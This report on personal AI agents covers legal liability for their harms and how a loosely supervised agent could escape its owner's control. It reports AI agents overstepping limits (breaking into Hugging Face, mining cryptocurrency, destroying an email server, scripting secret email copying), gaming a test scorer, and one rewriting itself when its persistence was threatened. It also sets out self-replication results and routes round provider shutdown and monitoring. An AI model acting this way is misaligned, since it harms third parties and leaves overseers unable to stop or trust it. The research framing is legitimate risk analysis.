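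Like the Cyber Resilience Act, the directive exempts free software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so it may cover companies that sell products built on OpenClaw but not OpenClaw itself. The directive does cover products that a business supplies free of charge, so Muse isn't exempt just because it costs nothing. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can also be a commercial activity, according to IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals.

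An ordinary owner isn't liable under these rules. Someone who substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer only if they then supply it or put it into service commercially, so a person who edits a personality file at home doesn't qualify. Owners can still be liable under national negligence law.

Under the directive, people can claim compensation only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. Someone might have a claim if a defect in a hosted agent deleted their family photographs. A damaged reputation or an unwanted sponsorship would not qualify.

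The harmed person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the link, a court must presume it once the person shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption. Courts can also order a defendant to disclose evidence, such as an agent's records, when a claim is plausible.

### American proposals and lawsuits

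The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to apply to an agent acting on its own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, citing Bloomberg). The law professor Gabriel Weil warned in the same coverage that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". An owner who was neither careless nor malicious might escape liability under both negligence and criminal law.

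Bills before Congress mostly target developers. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers to be liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, and a draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make them liable even if they took reasonable care. The AI AGENT Act would have the federal standards agency find or develop ways to verify an agent's identity and its user's consent. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says it is still unclear who pays when an agent misreads an ambiguous request, exceeds its authority or follows a planted instruction.

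People harmed by someone else's use of AI have also sued the developer. A woman alleges that ChatGPT fuelled the delusions of a former boyfriend who stalked her (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, 2026). An insurer is suing OpenAI over 58 court filings that a policyholder made with ChatGPT's help (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Alleges AI Chatbot Engages In Unauthorized Practice Of Law*). Both cases concern chatbots, so they will settle little about agents that act without their owners' involvement.

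### The gym booking, part by part

If the member who lost a place on the waiting list sued Andrew Bird, the agent's owner, the claim would depend on general negligence principles. The incident happened in Australia, where neither AB 316 nor the European directive applies.

1. Duty: other members were the people most likely to suffer from an attempt to move up the queue. But what they could lose was a chance to attend a class, and a court might not recognise a duty to protect that.
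2. Breach: it wasn't careless to let an agent make bookings. Asking whether it could move him to the top, without telling it to change nothing, might have been. Bird leads an AI team, so a court might expect him to know the risk. The official advice to review such actions came out in August, more than three months after the event, so it is weak evidence of what he should have done in April.
3. Causation: the agent would not have cancelled the reservation if Bird hadn't asked about the queue. The cancellation also needed a booking system that didn't check who was cancelling, so a court could hold several parties partly responsible. Whether the result was foreseeable depends on the description. Few people would expect an agent to test a flaw on a real customer, but someone had to lose a position for Bird to gain one.
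4. Damage: if the class was worth $25 and the member had an 80 per cent chance of getting in, the loss was about $20.

Bird would have a reasonable defence on breach and a strong one on damage. In California he could not have blamed the agent's autonomy, but he could still have argued that the cancellation was unforeseeable and that others were at fault.

| Other defendant | Argument for liability | Main defence |
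|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's developers | The defaults let the agent act without asking | They warned owners and offered stricter settings |
| Anthropic, which made the model | The model ran a live test on a stranger's booking | It is hard to prove that one bad decision is a defect |
| The gym and its software supplier | Their system let one customer cancel another's place | The agent exploited the flaw without permission |

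The gym is probably the member's best target for a claim, because it already had a relationship with the member and was responsible for the service. It could also have put the member back at the top of the waiting list, which would have been worth more than damages. The European directive wouldn't have helped even if this had happened in Europe in 2027, because it doesn't compensate for a lost place on a waiting list.

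### Obstacles to a claim

A good legal claim is useless if nobody can identify the agent's owner. MJ Rathbun's owner never gave a name, so Shambaugh had nobody to sue unless a court ordered GitHub or another company to identify the account holder. Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could refuse any agent that doesn't carry identification naming its owner, like a dog's collar. This would help only on websites that required it, and wouldn't help a person attacked on the agent's own blog.

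Most known losses are also too small to justify a lawyer. Moffatt represented himself and, 15 months after booking his flights, won C$812.02 from a company that had admitted the chatbot's words were misleading. Yao wants courts to use the log of exchanges between owner and agent as the main evidence of where things went wrong, but the owner of a self-hosted agent holds that log and can edit it.

Neither AB 316 nor the European directive requires owners to insure their agents, although most countries require drivers to have insurance. Whether a home insurance policy would pay for an agent's mistakes depends on the policy's wording, and owners may not find out until they make a claim. If the owner is uninsured and has few savings, a harmed person could win in court and still collect nothing, which is one reason to sue a company instead.

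## How could a personal agent escape its owner's control?

In all five 2026 cases that made the news, the owner could still switch the agent off. Four things would have to happen for a loosely supervised agent to go rogue.

1. The agent's aims depart from its owner's.
2. The owner doesn't notice, or notices too late.
3. The agent can keep running without the owner's help.
4. The agent survives attempts to stop it.

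The United Nations' scientific panel on AI similarly describes loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

Suppose people run 100,000 loosely supervised agents. Each year, one in 100 seriously departs from its owner's wishes, and one in ten of those goes unnoticed. Of these 100 unnoticed agents, one in 50 can run without its owner, and one in ten of those survives attempts to stop it. That comes to 0.2 rogue agents a year, or one every five years. These rates are invented, but they show how much the total depends on agents' ability to run alone and survive. If one in five could run alone and one in five of those survived, the total would be four a year. Multiplying average rates would also give too low a total, because the same agents can be both easier to forget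 and better able to run alone, such as those on rented servers with automatic payment.

### How an agent's aims depart from its owner's

An OpenClaw agent can edit its own personality file. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) describes the danger of "compositional drift", in which small, reasonable updates add up to behaviour that nobody authorised.

Tallam tested whether restoring the original file undoes such a change. GPT-4.1 mini played the agent, and GPT-4.1 scored its answers to five difficult questions, such as how to handle a suspicious payment. The edit replaced instructions to reason carefully and admit uncertainty with instructions to give quick, decisive answers with few caveats. In some conditions, the agent also built up memories while the edited self-description was in use.

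| Condition | Score for the quick, decisive style | Match with the current self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the style score by 5 points, and 3.4 of those points remained after Tallam restored the file. An owner who replaces a bad SOUL.md with an old copy may therefore not get the agent's old behaviour back.

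The test was small, and all its models, including the judge, came from one family. The memories came from simulated users who kept rewarding speed and confidence. No agent gathered such memories under the original description, so some of the remaining change may come from those users' preferences rather than from the edit. Tallam wrote the edit, so the test measured how long a change lasts, not how often agents make one.

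*MicroVerse* (2026) placed 25 simulated agents on a grid where they had to reach water to survive, and let them revise their own profiles when they reflected on events. In the pilot data, the agents added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles, 27 of them about self-deception. Drift can evidently add stated moral boundaries as well as remove them, though the study measured only what agents wrote about themselves, not what they did.

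Few owners could detect such drift. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a framework for personal agents, acknowledges that its developers have no way to detect drift when users, other agents or automated processes keep changing a SOUL.md file. Comparing dated copies would catch changes to the text but wouldn't show whether the model is reading the file. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) notes that contributors to OpenClaw and other agent software have reported sessions that resume without their initial instructions. The file on disk stays intact in these cases.

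An agent can also pursue its owner's goal but break the limits around it, as Andrew Bird's did with the gym's waiting list. In a more drastic example from the laboratory study of OpenClaw agents, an agent called Ash destroyed its own email server to protect a secret (Bau Lab, 2026). Ash had consistently refused more than a dozen variants of instructions planted by outsiders, but it still went too far on its own.

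### Experiments on goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated stock market, where the agent managed a fund with a stated goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In some runs, news articles and emails from stakeholders pushed the agent towards a competing goal, such as profit. In others, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions.

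The drift score compares the agent's investments with those it made in an undisturbed run. If it put 80 per cent of its budget into suitable stocks when undisturbed and 60 per cent under pressure, the score is 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift and 1 means complete drift.

The researchers ran each setting 20 times on four models from 2024. When the instructions simply told the agent to maximise profit, scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most. Also telling the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly for every model. An owner who texts an errand to an agent probably writes something closer to the weaker instruction.

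In the runs with a temporary goal, agents drifted more the longer they had spent on that goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given strong instructions in these runs, never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps. All the models were worse at selling stocks they should no longer have held than at choosing what to buy.

Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they filled the context with repeated text, to put more distance between the instructions and the decision, the models drifted much less than in the original runs. The models drifted more when the context was filled with examples of the agent giving meaningless replies. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind that explanation were not statistically significant.

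*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They showed almost no drift under 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had them take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. After GPT-4o mini had spent 32 steps on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten steps. Most of the other models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already had.

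In another test, each run used the same model throughout, and after 15 steps the researchers replaced the goal in the model's standing instructions without sending a message about the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched to the new one.

Owners can create both situations by accident. An owner who moves an agent to a better model may give that model the weaker one's history. MJ Rathbun's owner switched models repeatedly. An owner who rewrites AGENTS.md changes the standing instructions but leaves the earlier conversation in the context. An agent that wakes every half hour adds 30 turns to its history in 15 hours, although compaction later shortens that history.

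These experiments provide little evidence about rogue agents. The drift they measured was holding the wrong shares. When Menon and colleagues tried a simulated emergency room, they found that the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting. They also gave each model only ten steps to recover, whereas a personal agent might run for months.

### Planted instructions and misfiring defences

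An outsider can change an agent's aims by planting instructions in its memory. Unlike gradual drift, this involves an attacker who has a reason to keep the agent running unnoticed.

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient after a context reset, Hindustan Times reports. The agent never ran the scripts or sent an email. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be a side effect of training the agent to resist planted instructions, but was uncertain. The incident happened inside OpenAI, where staff could examine the records, but an individual owner might never look at a script that the agent had not run.

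### Why the owner might not notice

Drift is hard to notice when an agent stops doing something. An agent that stops forwarding unpaid bills doesn't tell its owner, and a heartbeat that produces no message looks the same to the owner whether or not the agent checked the inbox properly. If the owner checks on the agent once a week, an unwanted change will last three and a half days on average, or 168 half-hourly heartbeats.

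Asking an agent to state its goal reveals some cases in which the goal has changed. Arike and colleagues did this at the end of each run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini, which drifted far more, did so in most runs. But Menon and colleagues saw agents whose messages suggested that they were following the goal while their investments did not fit it. A reassuring answer is therefore weak evidence, and the owner would do better to check the sent emails or the bank statement.

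### What an agent needs to run alone

An agent needs a model, a computer, money and accounts. Most owners already let their agent use some of these but can still take them away.

| Need | What the owner may have handed over | What still ties the agent to its owner |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A key to the owner's account with a provider | The owner can cancel the key, and the provider can suspend the account |
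| Computer | A home computer or rented server, with permission to run commands | The owner can unplug the machine or close the rental account |
| Money | A saved card, or a browser signed in to a payment service | The owner or the bank can block the card |
| Accounts | Email, chat apps and perhaps a hosting account | The owner can change passwords and disconnect the agent |

An agent can run for months without its owner's help if a card pays the provider automatically and the owner doesn't read the statements. The agent needs no unusual skill to do this, but the owner can still stop it.

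To get beyond its owner's reach, a personal agent would have to move to another computer. The agent is much easier to copy than the model it uses. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, estimates that the files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes. The software around them is free, and the model can stay on its provider's servers. In the essay's example, Alice tells her agent to copy itself to a rented server, and it does so overnight using her hosting account, which leaves her with two agents that have the same personality.

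Alice asked for the copy and pays for it, so she hasn't lost control. But if she later deletes the agent on her laptop and forgets about the server, the copy will keep running. So an agent could outlast its owner's attempt to stop it even if it has no instructions about survival.

A copy that no longer depends on Alice's accounts would need its own income to pay for the server and the model. According to the essay, people have used agents to try prediction markets, gig work and launching cryptocurrencies. Many of these attempts fail, and the author finds it very difficult to separate the successes from the hype. People might also provide the money or server, either because the agent persuades or pays them or because they like the idea of an independent agent.

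### Attempts to stop it

To stop an agent, its owner needs to know everywhere it runs and every key it holds. If the owner can no longer stop it, others may be able to. A hosting company can shut down the server, a model provider can refuse the agent's requests, and a bank can block its card. *Personality Self-Replicators* adds that someone might exploit a flaw in the agent's software to shut it down, although the software's developers will be fixing such flaws.

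Each of these parties first has to find the agent. A hosting company would see a small web application that calls a model, much like thousands of others. A model provider sees far more, because every request contains the text the model reads, often including the personality file. But the provider can't easily tell whether the owner is content with what the agent is doing.

If an agent uses only one model provider, that provider can stop it at its next request by suspending the account. *Personality Self-Replicators* calls this partly effective, because the same agent can run on other companies' models. The essay discusses suspension as a possibility and gives no example of a provider stopping a runaway agent. The owner of the agent MJ Rathbun had spread its work over several providers, so a suspension by one would probably have slowed it rather than stopped it. The owner, too, would have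 had to cancel every API key to be sure of cutting it off.

An agent whose model runs on its own machine doesn't need a provider. When the essay appeared, its author thought that only the most sophisticated models could work as long-running agents. By May, Qwen3.6-27B had completed long unattended tasks in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Anyone can download this model, and it runs on one data-centre graphics processor. The paper also places it within the size limit for the best consumer graphics cards. Few laptops or cheap rented servers have such hardware, so most agents still depend on a provider.

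According to the essay, shutting these agents down would range from simple to very difficult, and the likely harm is comparable to that of computer viruses. The greater worry is that copies would vary as agents edited their files, and the longest-surviving versions would leave the most copies. An early response would then matter a great deal. This is still a prediction, and the essay reports no population of agents spreading in this way.

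### Tests of self-replication

Most research on agents that copy themselves concerns the harder case in which the model moves with the agent. In November 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, set out the "rogue replication" threat model, in which, as Air and colleagues summarise it, agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Developers' policies have since given replication less weight. Anthropic at first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, made it a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so that it no longer delays a release.

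*RepliBench*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, tests the skills an agent would need to copy itself to another computer. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, cover obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the very large files that make up the model), setting up the copy and keeping it running. The five models in the original study posed no credible threat, but they could do many of the parts. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of passing at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families. This measure is generous, since a model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of single tries will succeed at least once in ten about half the time.

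AISI runs the tests in an isolated environment and, where possible, simulates services such as payment processors and cloud providers. A model that fails any of the tests probably can't replicate by itself, but one that passes them all might still be unable to do every step in order, on real systems, without anyone noticing.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent. AISI still judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The models did best at simplified versions of getting money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on a new machine and keep their access to it. Even a model with an independent 60 per cent chance of completing each of four stages would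 complete all four in only about 13 per cent of attempts.

Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, later tested the whole sequence at once. They told an agent to break into a deliberately insecure test machine and set up a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81 per cent. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 per cent. These rates leave out runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs, and its rate was 15 per cent when those were counted. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a freely available model instead.

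In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B was given a single instruction and spread across four machines on three continents in under three hours by copying its own weights. The machines had none of the defences of a real company, each had a powerful graphics processor, and the researchers told the agent which one to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to this kind of spread is probably finding suitable, vulnerable machines on the open internet.

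A personal agent faces a trade-off between these two kinds of copying. The larger Qwen model in the tests is about 119 gigabytes, more than two million times the size of a set of personality files. Copying only the files is quick and works on almost any computer, but leaves the agent dependent on a provider that can cut it off. Copying a model as well removes that dependence but requires scarce hardware.

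Newer work suggests that hardware may become less of an obstacle. Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an investment newsletter's account of a 2026 Anthropic study, describes researchers running a model on 15 linked Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, or about 700 in the half hour between heartbeats. That is too slow for most of what personal agents do. In a separate test on eight simulated devices that were easy to access, a larger model installed a small one on all eight in four of five trials. Anthropic's researchers reportedly expect small models to be able to spread themselves without a larger model by the end of the year.

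All of these tests measure whether a model can replicate when told to, but a loosely supervised agent would also have to start without instruction. Air and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when under operational pressure and with access to a computer cluster. As of December 2025, however, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. Air and colleagues expect training on longer tasks to make attempts more likely, because an agent that keeps running and controls more resources finishes more of its work.

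## Are barely watched agents a likelier source of rogue AI than deliberate releases?

The answer depends on how many agents of each kind there are, how often one leaves control, and how often it then survives attempts to stop it. Multiplying the three gives the number to expect in a year:

expected lasting rogue agents = number of agents × chance that each leaves control × chance that it then survives

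The formula includes survival because an agent that misbehaves for an afternoon and then stops is a much smaller problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Experts disagree about how likely such cases are.

All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Loosely held agents | Deliberately released agents |
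|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 300,000 | 100 |
| Chance that each leaves control in a year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Agents that leave control in a year | 3 | 50 |
| Chance that one of these survives | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Lasting rogue agents in a year | 0.03 | 0.5 |

A loosely held agent leaves control when it acts against its owner's wishes and the owner doesn't step in, while a released agent does so when its maker gives up the means to direct it. The example assumes that half of all releases fail at this step, perhaps because the program crashes or the maker keeps a password.

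On these figures, deliberate releases would produce a lasting rogue agent every two years and loosely held agents one every 33 years, which would make deliberate releases about 17 times as likely a source.

Barely watched agents would be the likelier source of rogue AI if the number leaving their owners' control exceeded the number of agents released deliberately. To match the 50 released agents, one barely watched agent in 6,000 would have to leave its owner's control each year. That break-even rate is low, since an owner with a single agent would expect to wait 6,000 years for it to happen.

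The figure of 300,000 agents is a guess. The earlier estimates put the number of barely watched self-hosted agents in February between about 9,600 and 516,000, which would put the break-even rate between one in 192 and about one in 10,300. The rate depends just as much on the number of releases. With 300,000 agents and 1,000 releases, it would be one in 600.

Survival may also differ between the two kinds of agent.

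| Survival of loosely held agents | Survival of released agents | Loosely held agents that must leave control each year to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 6,000 |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 60 |

If planning made a deliberately released agent a hundred times as likely to survive, one in 60 barely watched agents would have to leave their owners' control every year for such agents to be the likelier source of rogue AI.

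The previous section used invented rates of one in 1,000 for an agent departing from its owner's wishes unnoticed, and one in 500 for such an agent then running alone and surviving. For 300,000 agents, that comes to 0.6 lasting rogue agents a year, slightly more than the 0.5 from deliberate releases. Both sets of figures look reasonable but give opposite answers, so the conclusion depends on which set is closer to the truth.

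### The case for barely watched agents

Hardly anyone has directly compared barely watched agents with deliberate releases as sources of rogue AI. Most of the people quoted here made one part of the case while writing about something else.

The obvious reason to worry about barely watched agents is how many there are. Even the lowest estimate, 9,600, is far larger than any plausible number of agents that people have deliberately released. A rare failure can therefore happen many times without anyone intending it.

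*The Missing Boundary*, a 2026 paper on how autonomous agents lose control, supports the point about intent. It describes controlled experiments in which the agents had legitimate tasks that they could complete. The researchers weakened the limits on what an agent was authorised to do, and separately gave it a chance to take an unsafe action. Neither change alone led to substantial violations, but together they consistently did, with several models and kinds of task.

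A personal agent can meet both conditions without its owner doing anything unusual. Compaction can erase a limit, as it apparently did with Summer Yue's inbox, and OpenClaw's defaults let an agent run any command. But the experiments can't show how often these conditions arise in people's homes, because the researchers created them. Breaking a rule is also only the first part of the formula, and the experiments didn't test whether the agents could survive an attempt to stop them.

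A loosely held agent also often starts with its owner's accounts, money and computer. A released agent would have to open its own accounts, and some companies would ask it to prove its identity. A loosely held agent is hidden because it acts under its owner's identity, at least until someone complains to the owner.

People may also be slow to recognise the risk. Shapira and colleagues note that users gradually learned to guard against earlier internet threats, and suggest that they may not adapt as quickly as persistent agents develop. The blog 12 Grams of Carbon called MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh the first case its author knew of in which a rogue AI had harmed a real person. The agent's owner barely supervised it, which fits the claim that barely watched agents are the likelier source of rogue AI, but this is one case and the owner's role remains uncertain.

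### The case for deliberate releases

People can deliberately design an agent to outlast its maker. In early 2026, a developer using the name Sigil published Automaton, open-source software for agents meant to support themselves. Conway Research's *automaton* describes a self-improving, self-replicating agent with "no human operator required" and says, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." According to SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research*, each agent creates its own cryptocurrency wallet when it starts. It can rent computing power, register web addresses and rewrite the description of its own identity, and a heartbeat process keeps it working.

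If a released agent has its own wallet, no owner can cut off its money by blocking a card. Other designs leave people even fewer ways to step in. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the prospect of agents that can pay for and extend their own operation. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) proposes a network of servers that copy themselves. A person sets up the first server, and after that only the economic settings that each copy inherits from its parent control the network. The researchers tested the code on replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a market for rented servers, but had not yet run it at full scale on the real ones.

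Someone who plans a release can also avoid relying on a model provider. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype computer virus that runs freely available models on the graphics processors of the machines it infects, so no provider could cut it off. Researchers built the prototype, and it isn't evidence that anyone has released such a virus.

Barely watched agents, by contrast, have usually been easy to stop. The five known failures all ended within about a week, and a provider can suspend an account without finding the owner. If the owner has done nothing to keep an agent running, there are probably several ways to shut it down.

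The record of barely watched agents covers only failures that somebody noticed, though, so it would miss an agent that kept running unseen on a rented server. The record of deliberate releases is also incomplete, since a maker has little reason to announce that an agent soon ran out of money.

Released agents may have less freedom than their makers intend. Sigil wrote of buying more servers for Conway Cloud so that there would be "more homes for automatons", but whoever runs those servers can presumably switch them off. An agent on someone's laptop is even easier to stop, whatever its description says, and if its owner forgets about it, it becomes a loosely held agent. SourcePulse counted 4,524 GitHub stars for the project three months after it began. If there was one running agent for every 45 stars, there were about 100, the number in the example. That ratio is only a guess, and few of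 those agents would have been impossible for anyone to stop.

*OpenLife* (2026) describes an experiment that shows what a partly released agent may do. Researchers set up agents to keep going in the open world. After the researchers lengthened the interval between one agent's wake-ups, it took the name sami and rewrote its personality file around a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". The researchers don't take this as proof of a stable identity, but they think a threat to an agent's persistence can change how it describes itself. The agents also changed strategy instead of stopping, writing less and choosing websites that suited them better. The researchers still controlled how often the agents woke, so the study is evidence of adaptation but not of escape.

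A released agent also needs a model that will cooperate. In the replication tests described earlier, GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs. Makers who want to avoid refusals and suspensions have to use freely available models, which are generally less capable, at least for now.

Most people with bad intentions also have little reason to release an agent. A thief wants the money, so giving up control would defeat the purpose. Furze's *Rogue AI* summarises a Financial Times report on attackers who built a system from two free agent frameworks and used up to eight agents to compromise 85 government accounts over four days. There is no sign that they wanted the agents to run without them. The people most likely to release an agent are enthusiasts, researchers and a few people who want chaos, so the number of releases may stay low.

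The risk from deliberate releases is low but not zero. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, argued in an older essay that even if we knew how to build safe superintelligent AI, it would be unclear how to stop people from building rogue systems. A single well-planned release could be enough if the agent survived and copied itself. Some of the objections come from people who share Sigil's technical interests. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, told Sigil that "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI was bad for the world, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. COAI Research's *Position* places Automaton among the risks of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence without any single takeover.

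### Agents inside AI companies

A third view is that the agents to worry about are those that AI companies run on their own computers, which belong to neither group. Much of the research on loss of control starts with such agents. In the main scenario of *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a laboratory's research agent starts to protect itself after a routine update and has copies running elsewhere by the time researchers try to isolate it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises a similar concern, that self-replication could take an agent beyond its developer's infrastructure.

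An agent's motive for going rogue can be ordinary. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that training rewards models for solving problems aggressively, by whatever means they can find. In METR's hardest tests, agents routinely tried to cheat. The report also discusses whether agents could already start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running inside a company without its permission. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, as Vermes reported in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*.

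PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026) relays a report that an agent from an Alibaba-affiliated research team began mining cryptocurrency without permission during training, which set off security alarms. Furze describes tests at Anthropic in which the models were wrongly told they had no internet access and mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise.

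The best documented case is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from the internet and each other got online and broke into Hugging Face's systems, mostly to find out how the test would score them.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

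If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 90,000, then between 0.8 and 3.5 per cent of the agents took part. This is at least 45 times the break-even rate of one in 6,000, and the agents reached it within a week rather than a year. That rate can't be applied to personal agents, because these agents had been told to hack and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Some of the tasks were also probably impossible, and the agents could share what they learned.

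The last two conditions seem to have mattered a good deal. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents were also more likely to join in the longer they worked. A persistent personal agent could be in a similar position if its owner asked for something unobtainable, such as a place in a full gym class, and didn't check on it for days.

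### Whether OpenAI watched its agents better

OpenAI had monitoring software, staff on call and detailed records, which hardly any individual owner has. By its own account, these achieved little at first.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Got around the block on internet access | At about this time, a team saw the messages and some of the forbidden access |
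| 26 to 27 June | Gained administrator access to an internal store of software packages | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the test and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4 to 5 July | Used the store so heavily that it failed | After a second alert, staff took the store offline and cancelled the agents' credentials |
| 7 to 8 July | Got online again and set up new message boards | OpenAI had resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
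| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 16 to 17 July | | Hugging Face announced an attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 to 20 July | Gained wide access to OpenAI's research systems | A new alert led staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and then to the connection |

OpenAI staff made the connection 23 days after the June alert and nine days after the attack began. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

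Most of the individual owners noticed sooner, but they had one agent each, and the harm was in their own inboxes or apps. An owner whose agent had quietly broken into another company might never have found out, whereas OpenAI eventually got an alert.

By the definitions used here, OpenAI's agents looked a lot like loosely held agents in those weeks. OpenAI was their known owner and could have stopped the test on 27 June, but its staff didn't think they needed to. Computer scientist Cal Newport goes further in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, calling it "spectacularly negligent" to give an agent hacking tools and run it for days with no attempt at monitoring. The alerts show that OpenAI did attempt monitoring, so its failure was mainly in how people responded.

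OpenAI emphasises that its customers' agents run with more protection. In preliminary experiments after the attack, adding the instructions and software used in ChatGPT cut the chance that a model would compromise systems during the test by more than a factor of 100. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Nobody outside the company has confirmed those results, and an OpenClaw owner can't count on equivalent protection. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that assessing how well the safeguards work was outside the investigators' remit. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations of both safeguards and causes in training.

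### Did the agents survive?

Many of OpenAI's agents left the company's control, but there is no evidence that any were still running after its response. Many stopped on 12 July because their runs ended, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many ended together.

The keys and code the agents left behind lasted longer. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found them and used them to regain administrator access. A later agent can thus benefit from an earlier one that has already stopped, which the formula doesn't account for. Shutting everything down also took time. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had stopped all work with that family of models, but it then found another copy in use and shut it down on 29 July.

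In the formula, one such incident a year would match the 0.5 lasting rogue agents from deliberate releases if each of the 700 agents had a one in 1,400 chance of surviving. But those chances aren't independent. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* points out that "1,200 agents" here means one model run 1,200 times, with the same training behind every run. (A second model was also involved, but Greenblatt puts its share at roughly 5 per cent of the activity.) Many personal agents also use the same few models.

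People also disagree about whether these agents went rogue. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautiously working out what it could do. Greenblatt found that agents worked hard to fool the automatic scorer but only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom discusses an article that denied the models had gone rogue. He calls the incident the clearest warning shot so far. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, also called it a major warning shot and feared it might be the last.

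An agent can be rogue without malice, so Carreira's point about intent doesn't determine whether these agents were rogue. They acted against their owner's wishes, but they don't meet the strict definition because OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening.

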